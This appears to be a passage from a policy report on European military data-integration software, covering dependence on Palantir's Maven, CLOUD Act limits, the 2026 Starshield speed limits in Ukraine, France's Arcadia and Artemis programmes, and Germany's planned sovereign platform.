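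A server's location also matters less than it seems to, because an administrator in Denver with the right password could read a server in Bonn. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key, so an army should hold its own keys. But the software has to decrypt a soldier's report and a radar track before it can compare them, and whoever administers the running software may be able to read both. An administrator who can change the access rules may also get around the labels that keep allies from opening a report.

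Switzerland shares Germany's worry. Desmarais writes that it has rejected Palantir at least nine times because of security concerns, and Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025) used internal documents to report on why Swiss authorities and the Swiss army turned the company down. These refusals show that officials considered the risk serious, but they aren't evidence that Palantir has leaked anything. There seems to be no public case of its staff misusing a European army's data.

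The obvious safeguard is for the army's own security-cleared staff to administer the system. If they need help from the supplier, they can reproduce the fault with invented data, or supervise an engineer working on the real system and close the engineer's account afterwards. This arrangement slows repairs and requires the army to find and keep enough skilled people.

### What the CLOUD Act covers

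People who fear that American authorities could obtain European data usually cite the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. Moving a file from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore doesn't protect it if the same American company can still retrieve it.

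The CLOUD Act is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it gives investigators no general right to look through a company's customer data. It amended a law on criminal investigations, under which investigators normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the contents of messages or files. But American intelligence agencies work mainly under other laws, so they may still be able to obtain data that the act doesn't cover.

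On a plain reading, the act wouldn't cover Palantir software that the Bundeswehr ran on isolated servers to which the company had no connection. American law defines remote computing as storage or processing offered to the public over a communications system, and selling software that an army runs itself doesn't obviously fit that definition. Even if a court decided that it did, Palantir could disclose only what it possesses or controls, and it would have no copy of the data, no password and no key.

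The answer could change if Palantir hosted the data, kept a backup, or received error logs that contained pieces of reports. Remote access is a harder case because American courts have disagreed about whether "control" means a legal right to obtain something or just the practical ability to do so. Under the broader view, a working login might count as control. No published ruling seems to deal with a foreign army's servers.

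Inside Telecom also claims that Berlin turned Palantir down because of the CLOUD Act, but Daum's published remarks mention no law. In practice, the two concerns have much the same remedy, because a company without access to the database can't hand over its contents to US authorities.

A European supplier wouldn't remove the legal problem entirely. The CLOUD Act can apply to a European provider that does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it. The EU also adopted a regulation in 2023 that lets authorities in one member state order service providers in another to produce data for criminal cases, wherever the data is stored. But a German government would probably find it easier to settle a dispute over access to data with Paris than with Washington. In a cable that became public in February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats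 to lobby against foreign data sovereignty laws, according to Digital Today.

### Leaving with more than a copy of the data

An army that stops using Palantir should be able to take copies of its reports and images, but its working methods are harder to transfer. These include the ontology, the rules for matching records, the conversions between formats and the applications that staff have built. Without them, a new supplier might receive a table in which thousands of vehicles have the status "3" and not know that 3 means two independent sources have confirmed the sighting.

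A British parliamentary report said that Palantir's programs give the government an "unacceptable point of weakness", Desmarais writes. Britain's health service can leave its contract with the company under a break clause, but it would still have to rebuild its applications. A photograph in The Jerusalem Post shows protesters in London in October urging the government to use the clause.

Open standards let different companies make compatible products, so a customer can change suppliers, as the German magazine Blätter explains. Its example is the Bundeswehr, which has announced a move to openDesk, an office suite developed for the German government. That switch is comparatively easy because many programs can open a letter or a spreadsheet. A battlefield application is harder to replace because no file format carries over its rules and screens.

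Justel wants to avoid the old arrangement in which "we give a manufacturer the system and then everything goes via them". According to UNDEF, he wants a system that any manufacturer can connect to and in which nobody owns the data exclusively. That would help, but somebody has to define the interfaces and keep them stable, and that company or office could become as hard to replace as Palantir. Even an army that owns every record in a database may be unable to use them elsewhere.

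The Dutch have chosen what their state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, calls a two-track policy, reducing their dependence on Palantir while they look for an alternative. Running two systems side by side costs more for a while, but staff can compare the results before they give up the old one. Other governments could at least rehearse leaving once a year by exporting everything, rebuilding one application on another supplier's system, and recording how long it took. No European armed force seems to have published the result of such an exercise.

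### If Palantir stopped supplying Europe

Palantir has no commercial reason to abandon its European customers, but American export controls or sanctions could stop it from supplying them with software or services. The effect on those customers would depend on which part of the service ended.

| What ends | First days | Later | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | The installed version keeps running | Security holes stay open; links to other systems fail as those systems change | A right to the source code, and staff who can repair it |
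| Licence | Nothing, or a lockout if the software checks for a valid licence | The army may breach its contract by carrying on | A licence that works without the supplier's approval |
| Support | Little, unless something breaks | Repairs take longer and new databases stay unconnected | Trained staff of the army's own |
| Services on the supplier's computers | These functions stop at once | Staff go back to manual work or find a substitute | A local replacement, tested beforehand |

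The last row matters most for language models if they run in somebody else's data centre.

NATO's contract isn't public, so it is unclear which of these rows apply to it. There is no public evidence that Palantir has built a hidden off-switch into its software, but a buyer could rule one out only by inspecting the code and every later update, which would be an enormous job.

A cut-off would most likely cause a slow decline. An army running the software on its own servers might have weeks or months before the gaps became serious, which would be enough time to switch to an existing system but not to build a new one.

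### What happened to Starshield

In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, stopped working on anything moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Drones that hunt Russian attack drones need to fly faster than that. The limit was gone on 24 October, according to *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said it was back by 12 November, according to *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (Reuters, 2026).

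At the time, Zelensky spoke of disruptions along the entire front line and in Russian-occupied areas. Two weeks later, a senior member of the Ukrainian military said the Starshield speed limit applied only over occupied territory. Another military source said Ukraine had lost many strike drones there and cancelled some missions. Myronyshena (2026) quotes both military sources in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

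Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for the limits on Starshield. In October SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, said such decisions were up to the US government. President Trump said he had made no such decision. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said Washington had given no order and the provider could decide under its terms of service, according to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026). After full speed returned, Musk wrote, "We simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown.

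In November, SpaceX denied that anything had changed (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington said on 25 November that the US government still hadn't explained who had imposed the limits or why, according to NV's *U.S. still claims ignorance on who limited Ukraine's access to Starshield*. A week later, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that, according to Kyiv, SpaceX had cited a technical issue, while Musk said he had restricted only Starlink.

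The senior Ukrainian source called it a political decision. A limit that follows the edge of occupied territory looks more like a setting than a random fault, but the pattern doesn't show who chose it. The confusion may be the most useful part of the story for a European defence ministry, because an army lost part of a vital American service in the middle of a war, got it back, apparently lost it again, and couldn't find out whom to ask.

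The case is much weaker evidence about whether Palantir could do the same. Every message over Starshield passes through SpaceX's network, so the company can impose a limit from its own offices. Someone could change software on an army's isolated servers only by going there or by hiding the change in an update that the army then installed. If Palantir hosted or remotely managed the system, the two cases would be much more alike. Ukraine was also relying on donated equipment and services, as Altman points out, whereas NATO is a paying customer. Ukraine is now developing its own satellite network, but its officials admit that it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's.

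### A central cloud or many small servers

France's answer to the risk of lost connections is a mesh architecture, a network of many local servers that can keep working when some are lost or cut off. In the article that UNDEF republished, Justel said Arcadia would be "highly decentralized". Command posts would get their data from servers deployed in the field, not from one cloud far behind the front. The army owns some of these servers and is buying more.

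If the French battalion across the bridge loses its link to headquarters, a map that comes from a central cloud freezes or disappears. With a local server, staff can still see what they knew before the link failed and add whatever their own soldiers report about the truck. Justel argued that if one part is destroyed or lost, the rest can carry on independently. He is right, and this matters a great deal against an enemy that jams radios and attacks command posts.

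His claim that a mesh is also easier to implement is less convincing. It may be easier to start with, since the army can add one hub at a time, but keeping the copies consistent is hard. In 2002 the computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that when the links between servers fail, no system can guarantee both that every server answers and that every answer is up to date. An army will usually want an answer even if it may be out of date, so its servers will sometimes give different answers.

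While the link is down, the battalion might learn that the truck is friendly while the brigade still shows it as unidentified. When the link returns, the software has to reconcile the two entries. It could keep the newer one, but that may be a guess by someone who never saw the truck. It could ask an officer, but after six hours without a connection she may have hundreds of such conflicts to resolve. In the meantime, each map should at least show when it last received data from the other servers.

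Many servers are also harder to protect than one. If each site had a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, and the risks were independent, a network of 40 sites would have a 33 percent chance of at least one break-in a year. Field servers probably face a higher risk than a guarded data centre, because an enemy might capture them. The army can limit the damage by keeping only local data on each server, but then the battalion has less data when it is cut off. Technicians also have to install each security update on every server, sometimes over a poor radio link.

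Public information only partly supports Justel's description of Maven as centralised. NATO's Maven brings data from many systems into one platform for several headquarters. But a shared platform can run in several data centres, with copies closer to its users. Neither NATO nor Palantir seems to have published how many servers Maven uses or what a headquarters can still do if its connection fails. Palantir says customers can install the software themselves, which also suggests that it doesn't have to run in one distant cloud.

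The French mesh is still partly a plan. In April a French corps commander, General Desmeulles, said the armed forces were on track to develop "a true distributed working capability", according to C4ISRNET's *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026). Justel was therefore comparing an unfinished French design with a product whose layout is mostly secret. The two could turn out to be more similar than he suggested, especially since large AI models need more computing power than a small field server usually has.

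### American parts in European systems

France does its heaviest military AI computing on a central machine called ASGARD. It has been running since September 2025 and is the most powerful supercomputer in Europe dedicated to defence AI, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. The French company Orange manages its software, and France fully controls its operation. But two American companies, Hewlett-Packard and Nvidia, designed the machine and supplied its chips, respectively. The French armed forces ministry acknowledges this dependency and wants strict data security rules for work with foreign companies now, and European hardware in the long run.

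Chips are a less risky dependency than an American cloud service, because a computer that France has already bought keeps working until it needs spare parts or replacement, while a cloud provider can close the account. The risk from an American language model depends on where it runs. A copy on the army's own servers would keep working, but staff could suddenly lose access to one they use over the internet. Governments that buy a "European" platform should ask the supplier for a list of all such dependencies and its plan in case one becomes unavailable.

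### Buying Palantir's software with limits

If even France's military supercomputer is partly American, a government might reasonably buy the best software available and limit what its supplier can do. *Palantir chief* (Coulter, 2026) reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, says some dependence on American technology is inevitable. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Alex Karp, has accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from it. Both men are selling the product, but Mosley has a point. However, some dependence on American chips is not a reason to give an American company the database as well.

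Admiral Vandier makes a better case, because he wants countries to control their data and be able to change suppliers but doesn't expect full technological autonomy soon. A contract like that would keep the software on the army's own servers and give the army control of the encryption keys. Army staff would test each update on a separate copy before installing it. The licence would keep working through a political dispute, and the supplier would have to deliver the data, the ontology and the matching rules in a documented form whenever the army asked.

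In principle, these terms would meet Daum's stated objection. They would also give soldiers a system that other armies have used in war, which the candidates on Germany's shortlist can't yet offer. But updates would be slower, and the army's own technicians would have more work. Palantir might also refuse some of the terms or charge heavily for them.

A contract offers only partial protection, however. If Washington ordered Palantir to stop, a European court might award damages years later, but it couldn't bring back the company's engineers during a crisis. A government also has the most bargaining power before it signs, but Britain renewed its agreement without inviting competitors. The case for buying with limits is strongest for an army that needs the software now, and weaker for the Bundeswehr, which has done without Maven so far and hopes to have its own platform next year.

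Vandier's idea of exchangeable suppliers also requires a second supplier. If Palantir knows that a customer has no alternative, it has little reason to make leaving easy. A working European system, even one that did somewhat less than Maven, would strengthen every European government's negotiating position, including that of governments that never bought it.

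## Arcadia: what France has built and tested

France wants Arcadia to be the alternative to Palantir that other European governments lack. The French army has tried the system in exercises at home and in Romania, but as of early December 2026 France doesn't seem to have announced a contract for the system's main software. In October, *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* (Lausson, 2026) still called Arcadia the "future" command software of the French armed forces.

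### Several programmes under one name

Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of France's procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), told Reuters in November that Arcadia would include multiple suppliers, The Jerusalem Post reported. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) reports that companies can bid for separate layers of the system. France doesn't seem to have published a list of the layers. In a system of this kind, one layer might store and connect the data, another might run the AI models, and a third might provide the maps and planning tools that staff see.

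One reason for this approach is that France already has some of the components. It has spent years on Artemis, the data-processing programme on which Arcadia builds, and the army has its own language model, Berthier, and a network of field servers. Officers also want to avoid repeating their past dependence on one manufacturer for everything.

Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) called Arcadia a digital "ecosystem" in its October headline. The term seems accurate, but it makes progress hard to judge. France could connect three of its existing programmes, call the result Arcadia and declare it operational, even if it did much less than Maven.

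General Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, said Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus had helped develop Arcadia. He didn't say what each company had built.

In December 2025, the armed forces ministry awarded a three-year agreement to Mistral AI, which makes language models, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs the agreement, which lets the armed services and bodies such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA run Mistral's models on their own computers. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, lists uses as different as drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling Pendragon, a robotic unit. Arcadia may well use the same models, but the agreement is much broader than Arcadia and doesn't show what Mistral has built for Arcadia itself.

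Safran.AI's ODIN software detects and identifies objects in drone video, according to Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*, which summarises a report by GICAT, a French defence industry association. ODIN could do for Arcadia what the yellow boxes do for Maven. But nobody seems to have confirmed that Arcadia includes it, and GICAT has an interest in presenting French products as ready for use.

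The part Airbus plays is the least clear. The company sells both satellite images and command software, so it could be supplying either.

Thales has the largest ambitions. La Lettre reports that it built a contender in five months and plans to bid for every layer. It competes with Systematic, the Danish company behind SitaWare, and ChapsVision, the French firm that France's domestic intelligence agency chose to replace Palantir. ChapsVision beat Thales and Atos, a French computer services company, for the first part of that contract in 2024, according to The Wald Brief. ChapsVision's licence could let other French state agencies use the software at no extra cost.

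| Part | Supplier | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis, for processing large amounts of data | Thales, originally in a joint venture with Atos | Working, according to one officer; could not designate targets in May |
| Berthier, for summaries and draft plans | The army itself | In use by staff officers |
| Other language models | Mistral AI | Ministry-wide agreement; use in Arcadia not public |
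| Image recognition | Probably Safran.AI | Its part in Arcadia not public |
| Field servers | Not public | Some in service; the army is buying more |
| Link between sensors and artillery | Thales supplies the artillery system | Under development |
| Main software layers | Open to bids | No award announced |

### What went wrong with Artemis

According to The Wald Brief, the DGA launched Artemis in 2017 to give French military intelligence, the DRM, a platform comparable to Palantir's Gotham, which had proved useful in Afghanistan. In 2022 the ministry moved from prototypes to a system for everyday use, and the article that UNDEF republished dates the project to that year.

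The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) placed the first order for that system on 24 June 2022 with Athea, a joint venture of Thales and Atos. Users had already tried out demonstration versions, and the agency wrote in *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022) that the results confirmed the platform's benefits. It promised a first application from 2023, for combining intelligence from many sources. The contract also covered three years of deployment, training and support. Later versions were to help with cybersecurity, maintenance, soldiers' health and maritime surveillance.

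About 100 experts were already working on the project, according to Thales' *ATHEA selected by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces*. Thales also promised a kit that would let other companies and universities build their own applications for Artemis. That is not an encouraging precedent for Justel's promise of an open Arcadia, since French AI startups later mocked Artemis, according to The Wald Brief.

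The Wald Brief describes years of delays and repeated budget overruns. In 2021 a member of parliament called Artemis "unworkable and unsuitable", but the ministry ordered the full system the following year. Several estimates put the cost at more than €120 million by 2024. The ministry considered cancelling the project, but DRM technicians argued that there was no credible alternative. The head of the DRM called it "a level of complexity beyond us", and the DGA took the project back. Thales kept the contract but had to speed up.

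Official documents confirm only part of this story. The DGA's announcement confirms the order date and the promise of delivery from 2023, but no official total cost for Artemis seems to be public. The Wald Brief doesn't name the member of parliament, and many of its other sources are anonymous. It also says that Athea took over in 2019, while Mönch's *Thales/Atos JV Secures Phase 3 Deal* says Thales and Atos formed the company in 2021. The general picture of a late and troubled project is still convincing, because even the officials who defended Artemis in 2026 claimed only that it finally worked.

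If the estimate is right, €120 million wasn't an enormous sum for a project of this kind. Britain now pays Palantir about £80 million a year. The lost time probably did France more harm than the expense, because in the meantime NATO bought Maven and began building applications on it.

It is also unclear who now owns the Atos share of the work. In a text for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, left-wing members wrote that the state had bought Atos's strategic activities, including Artemis, for €410 million in June 2025. They also wrote that Artemis would replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency, but the agency had chosen ChapsVision, so their account of the sale may also be unreliable.

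Like Artemis, France also had trouble with SIA C2, a command and data-analysis project led by Thales and the French company Sopra Steria. The armed forces ended it in 2025 after repeated technical failures, according to The Wald Brief. They immediately bought SitaWare instead. No official account of the decision seems to be public, and The Wald Brief's phrase "endless technical failures" probably reflects the frustration of the officers it interviewed.

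The purchase suggests that French officers will accept a foreign European product if it works. It also gives Systematic an advantage in the competition for Arcadia, because some French staff will already know its software.

In May 2026 a senior officer who had supervised Artemis told The Wald Brief, "Today, Artemis works." A military engineer expected "something resembling a real alternative to Maven" by 2027. The officer's claim is plausible if it means that Artemis can collect and process data for intelligence analysts. But a system for office analysts is still some way from one that a brigade could use to run a battle.

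### Exercises in Romania and France

By June the army had tested Arcadia in at least two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, according to UNDEF. France also planned to connect Arcadia to allied systems at the June exercise in Poland.

France doesn't seem to have published details of what it tested in Romania or during Orion 26. A whole headquarters might have used Arcadia, or a few engineers might have tested it while the staff worked with their usual software. The number of command posts, users and data sources is also unknown, as is whether anyone deliberately cut the links between the servers.

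If the tests had been a clear success, Justel would probably have said so when he promoted Arcadia to journalists in June. Still, they show that the army has a version it can take into the field, and soldiers may have found faults that an office demonstration would not have revealed.

France could let outside researchers watch an exercise, as the American 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven, and report how long staff needed to learn the system and which tasks they still did without it.

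*Amendement N° 350* (Hervieu, Girard and colleagues, 2026) would have required the government to report every year from 2027 on spending on AI for command, trials with the armed forces and the use of French systems by allies. The lower house of the French parliament rejected it. The government can still publish such a report voluntarily.

### Ready in mid-2027 or at the end of the year?

France presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026. Lausson reported afterwards that it would not enter service before the end of 2027. But in November, Lahousse told Reuters that the DGA planned to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and to have an operational version ready for field deployment by mid-2027.

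The two dates may refer to different stages. A first version could be ready for a few headquarters in the summer, with formal entry into service for the armed forces at the end of the year. Alternatively, France might have brought the schedule forward between September and November. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed, so other governments planning around Arcadia may want to ask what Lahousse meant by "operational".

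NATO took 15 months to clear Maven for full use, which is a rough guide to what is realistic. If France signed its main contracts at the end of December 2026 and took as long, it would finish in March 2028.

The comparison isn't exact. NATO bought a finished product, while France has to make software from several companies work together. But the French army has been testing parts of Arcadia since before it chose the suppliers for the main layers, and it doesn't have to satisfy 32 governments. A limited version in a few French headquarters by mid-2027 seems possible, but it seems very unlikely that Arcadia could take over most of what Maven does by then.

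As of early December, France doesn't seem to have announced the first contracts, although it still had a few weeks to meet Lahousse's target. They will matter more than another presentation because they would at least show which layers France considers ready to buy and whether the companies have to deliver a working system by a fixed date.

La Lettre calls Arcadia a multi-billion-euro programme, but France doesn't seem to have published a total cost or the number of years it covers. La Lettre's figure might include servers, training and decades of support, so it can't be compared directly with the price of a Maven licence.

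In a Sénat debate on 2 June, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, defended a plan to add €36 billion to military spending for the period up to 2030. Arcadia will have to compete for a share of that money with ammunition, aircraft and everything else the armed forces want.

France has also tried to speed up its purchases of AI. On 19 June Vautrin designated defence AI an essential security interest, a status under European law that permits exceptional purchasing procedures. She said this could cut some delays from months to weeks, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The status covers AI in systems that enable or prevent the use of force. The ministry didn't mention Arcadia, but a command system connected to artillery seems to qualify.

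Faster purchasing would have only partly helped Artemis. The DGA signed that contract in 2022, and the hardest problems seem to have come from the software. Shorter procedures could help small companies that can't wait a year for a decision. But officials could also use them to choose a familiar supplier without much competition, which would be a poor start for an open system.

### Why the EU refused to fund it

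France also asked the European Commission to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest. The label is for projects in which at least four member states work together to strengthen Europe's defence industry and armed forces. The Commission decided that Arcadia didn't meet the criteria.

Most of what is known about the refusal comes from internal German government notes that Politico obtained and TNW summarised. According to the notes, the EU initially earmarked €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia. France tried to keep the money, failed, and then criticised the decision. The Commission left France free to apply again once the project was more mature.

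The Commission doesn't seem to have published its assessment, so it is unclear which criteria Arcadia failed. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reports that the project was, for now, too exclusively French. The successful projects each brought together about ten companies from several countries. That explanation fits what is public about Arcadia's suppliers, since only one of the four named companies, Airbus, has roots in several European countries.

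If Arcadia cost €2 billion, a grant of €3.3 million would cover less than 0.2 percent of it. The European label would have mattered more than the money, because France could have presented Arcadia to allies as a European project instead of a French product for sale.

The Commission was deciding whether Arcadia met the rules for a joint European project, so its refusal wasn't a judgment on the software's quality either. Even an excellent system could fail that test if it came from France alone.

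A contract for Systematic would make Arcadia somewhat more European, but a Danish supplier wouldn't automatically bring the Danish government into the project. To have a better chance next time, France would probably have to let other governments help decide what Arcadia does, and give their companies a substantial part of the work. That would address the main political weakness of the French offer, but it could slow the project just as France is trying to field it in 2027.

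### France's case to its allies

Vautrin told the French Senate in June that her ministry fully supported Arcadia, TNW reported. She presented it as a sovereign alternative to Maven that could still work with allied systems.

She is more flexible about American technology than that might suggest. In the debate on 2 June, a senator wanted the military budget law to name France's dependence on American cloud services and software. Vautrin said she understood the wish to reduce that dependence, but opposed the amendment. She argued that an obligation would not be worth its cost because the ministry owns its internal systems and its own staff run them. In its June announcement, her ministry similarly spoke of controlling the dependencies that France accepts, which implies that some will remain.

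The chief of the defence staff was blunter in October. Boursorama quoted him as saying that control over data would be central to sovereignty and that France couldn't rely on China or the United States for it. It is striking that the head of a NATO member's armed forces mentioned the alliance's leading power alongside China. His argument is stronger for the database and the software that runs on it than for the hardware, since even the ministry's own AI supercomputer uses American chips.

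Some opposition politicians also want an alternative. Members of the left-wing party La France insoumise proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale that would have made developing a replacement for NATO's Maven part of the military budget law. With support from such different parties, Arcadia may be more likely than many defence projects to survive a change of government.

Justel has made the most detailed case to allies. He called Arcadia "our response to Maven" and asked whether France should adopt the American system "blindly". He also said that NATO's Maven certainly didn't perform as well as the version American forces use. If that's true, European governments might be judging Maven by American results they couldn't reproduce. But Justel gave no measurements, and he was promoting a competing system.

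He said that France had demonstrated Arcadia to NATO and that several countries were interested. According to him, European partners say they have "kind of gone with Maven because there's no choice" and would choose a European alternative if one existed. He didn't name any of them. Such remarks don't commit an ally to buying Arcadia, and no foreign government seems to have announced an order for it.

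The promise of an open system is probably France's best argument. Justel said that France had invited "all the major players in artificial intelligence" to take part. The Netherlands expects to combine software from several European companies, so an open system would be more attractive to it than a closed French product. A country could keep its own map or language model and take only the parts of Arcadia it lacked.

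Whether Arcadia is really open will depend on the contracts. If Thales won every layer, the interfaces might still be public, but other companies would have to persuade Thales to fix faults on its side of the connection. France could reduce this risk by awarding layers to different companies and publishing the interfaces before development begins. It could also pay an outside company to replace one layer during a test, which would show allies that layers can be replaced in practice.

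Justel's idea that everyone should be able to share all the data also needs limits, because allies won't want every manufacturer to see where their soldiers are hiding. He was presumably objecting to manufacturers that treat an army's data as their own property, but allies would still want written access rules.

Colonel Frédéric Vola, who heads the army staff's planning and capability office, said that Britain had a well-established concept for its own system but not yet all the technological building blocks. Arcadia, too, arguably has a well-established concept but still lacks some of the technology.

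## Germany's own platform and its reservations about Arcadia

Germany wants to exchange data with Arcadia, but it doesn't want the French system to replace the platform the Bundeswehr is seeking for itself. German officials said so bluntly in internal notes that leaked in September 2026. The Bundeswehr hopes to have a prototype by mid-2027, about when France wants to field Arcadia.

### What German officials wrote

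Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali reported on the notes for Politico on 3 September. According to TNW, which summarised their article, the officials wrote that working with France on Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts to build a sovereign data-integration platform". They objected that Arcadia's data and technology came only from French defence companies, and named Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. But they accepted that Germany would have to share information with Arcadia so that a later German system could work alongside it.

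It is unclear which ministry these officials work for, and their notes aren't necessarily government policy. The German defence ministry declined to comment to Politico. But officials are usually franker in internal notes than in a joint declaration, and these notes help explain why "comparable German solutions" appears next to Arcadia in the July text.

A separate note put Arcadia on the agenda for talks between Chancellor Merz and his defence minister, Boris Pistorius, the following week. That week, on 10 September, Reuters reported that Vice Admiral Daum, whose cyber command is responsible for Germany's own project, expected a prototype in 2027. In November Germany was still comparing German and other European products. If Merz and Pistorius agreed to work with France on Arcadia, they evidently didn't mean it to replace the national platform.

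### How French is Arcadia?

The officials were wrong to call Airbus simply French. The German and French governments have each long owned about 11 percent of the company, Spain owns about 4 percent, and Airbus's defence division is based near Munich.

Airbus and the German drone maker Quantum Systems are also competing with two German companies, Helsing and ARX Robotics, to build a similar system for the Bundeswehr. The system, Uranos KI, is meant to monitor NATO's eastern flank by combining data from drones, radars, cameras and satellites into one picture in almost real time. The project costs about €170 million, and two battalions of the German brigade in Lithuania should get a first version by mid-2027, according to *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*.

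The other three companies are more clearly French. The French state and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation each own about a quarter of Thales. Safran.AI belongs to Safran, an engine maker in which the French state is a large shareholder. Mistral's ownership is more international. It raised about €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, the German broadcaster DW reported. Most of the money came from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

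Owning shares gives only limited control over the software, though. Germany's Airbus shares wouldn't let a Bundeswehr technician read or change the source code. If Airbus engineers in France write the company's part of Arcadia under a French government contract, Germany might need permission from Paris to use or modify it. A Dutch shareholder doesn't change much for Mistral either, because the company is headquartered in Paris and must follow French law.

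Germany's defence ministry would need to know who can repair the software, which government controls its export and who decides what goes into the next version. For Arcadia, all three answers are probably France, so the officials' concern was reasonable even though their list was too simple. The European Commission seems to have had a similar concern when it rejected Arcadia as a joint European project.

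The French armed forces ministry didn't respond to Politico's questions. Catherine Vautrin's promise that Arcadia would meet NATO standards covers data exchange but not dependence on French companies. France came closest to answering that objection in November, when the deputy head of its procurement agency told Reuters that Arcadia would have multiple suppliers, though they could all be French. Giving Germany the right to inspect and modify the code would be a more convincing answer.

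Each government also suspects the other of promoting its own industry. TNW writes that critics regularly accuse Germany of favouring German arms companies, while Berlin treats French appeals to European sovereignty as marketing for French companies. Both suspicions have some basis. France is offering its allies a "European" alternative that relies heavily on French suppliers, and most of the tools the Bundeswehr was reviewing in September came from German companies. The joint fighter project had also just collapsed after years of disputes between Dassault and Airbus, which probably added to the distrust.

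Germany's reservations about Arcadia don't extend to all French technology. The French company ChapsVision was a candidate to supply the Bundeswehr's platform. In civil administration, according to Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), France and Germany planned to reach a binding agreement with Mistral and the German software company SAP by mid-2026.

The likely difference is who runs the programme. When ChapsVision competes for a German contract, German officials write the requirements and can turn the company down. French officials have already made many of those decisions for Arcadia. If that is Berlin's concern, giving Germany a say in the design could do more to address it than adding a few German subcontractors.

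### What the Bundeswehr wants to build

The Bundeswehr plans to build a private cloud for data processing and AI over the coming years. A private cloud is a set of computers and software services reserved for one organisation's use. One crucial part is software that combines information from different databases, according to osna.fm's summary of an April report in the newspaper Handelsblatt.

Suppose one database holds an intelligence report about a Russian transport unit, another holds satellite images and a third lists the positions of German troops. An analyst who wants to know whether a truck near a bridge belongs to that unit may currently have to search each database separately. The new platform should let her search them together and see the results on one map.

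Burger reported in April that the German army also wants AI to analyse battlefield data faster than people can. This differs somewhat from searching old records, which can take a minute without harm, because a map of moving vehicles needs constant updates. A cloud in a German data centre suits the records but would be of limited use to a brigade that has lost its connection. The Bundeswehr doesn't seem to have explained publicly how its platform would work in that case, whereas France has at least described a network of field servers for Arcadia.

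### Three companies, 30 tools or a handful?

In April, Handelsblatt reported a shortlist of three companies: Almato from Stuttgart, Orcrist from Berlin and ChapsVision from Paris. The Bundeswehr planned to evaluate their software over the summer and award a contract by the end of the year.

In September the German military was reviewing 30 AI tools, most of them from German companies, according to Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*, which carries the Reuters report on Daum's remarks. In November a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Germany had narrowed the field to "a handful of solutions", which did not include Palantir.

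The September figure of 30 offers probably comes from an earlier stage of buying than the shortlist of three. *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026) calls the review a *Markterkundung*, or market survey, which German procurement officials use to find out what companies can offer before they start a formal competition.

No public account seems to explain why a survey was under way months after a shortlist. The three companies may have been early favourites before the Bundeswehr decided to look more widely. Or the April list may have covered only the software for combining databases, while the September survey also included tools for analysing live battlefield data. The second explanation would fit the different descriptions of the project, and both could be true.

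The reports also count different things. One company can offer several tools, and one "solution" may combine tools from several companies. The most likely sequence is a first list of three, a broader survey of 30 offers and then a new shortlist of perhaps five. The November report didn't name the candidates, so Almato, Orcrist and ChapsVision may not all still be on the shortlist.

The Bundeswehr is comparing about 30 products and doesn't plan to introduce them all, so the headline about "dozens" of AI systems is a misreading of the same survey.

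### A prototype in 2027, full use in 2028

Daum told Handelsblatt he was "optimistic" that the Bundeswehr would have a prototype in the second quarter of 2027, and he expected full introduction in 2028. Reports that Germany will deploy its platform "from 2027" probably refer to the prototype, which a few staff might test long before the whole Bundeswehr can rely on the platform. TNW's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* put the prototype about 18 months away, but in September 2026 the end of the second quarter of 2027 was less than ten months away.

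The target of awarding a contract by the end of 2026 now looks hard to meet. Daum said in September that the exploration was continuing, and by early December Germany doesn't seem to have announced a winner. The Bundeswehr could sign a small contract for the prototype first and choose its main supplier later, which would be sensible given how little is known about the candidates.

Full introduction in 2028 is ambitious but possible. If the Bundeswehr signed a contract at the end of this year, it would have up to 24 months to introduce the system. That is nine months more than NATO needed to clear Maven, but the Bundeswehr may first have to finish developing its product.

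### 80 percent of what?

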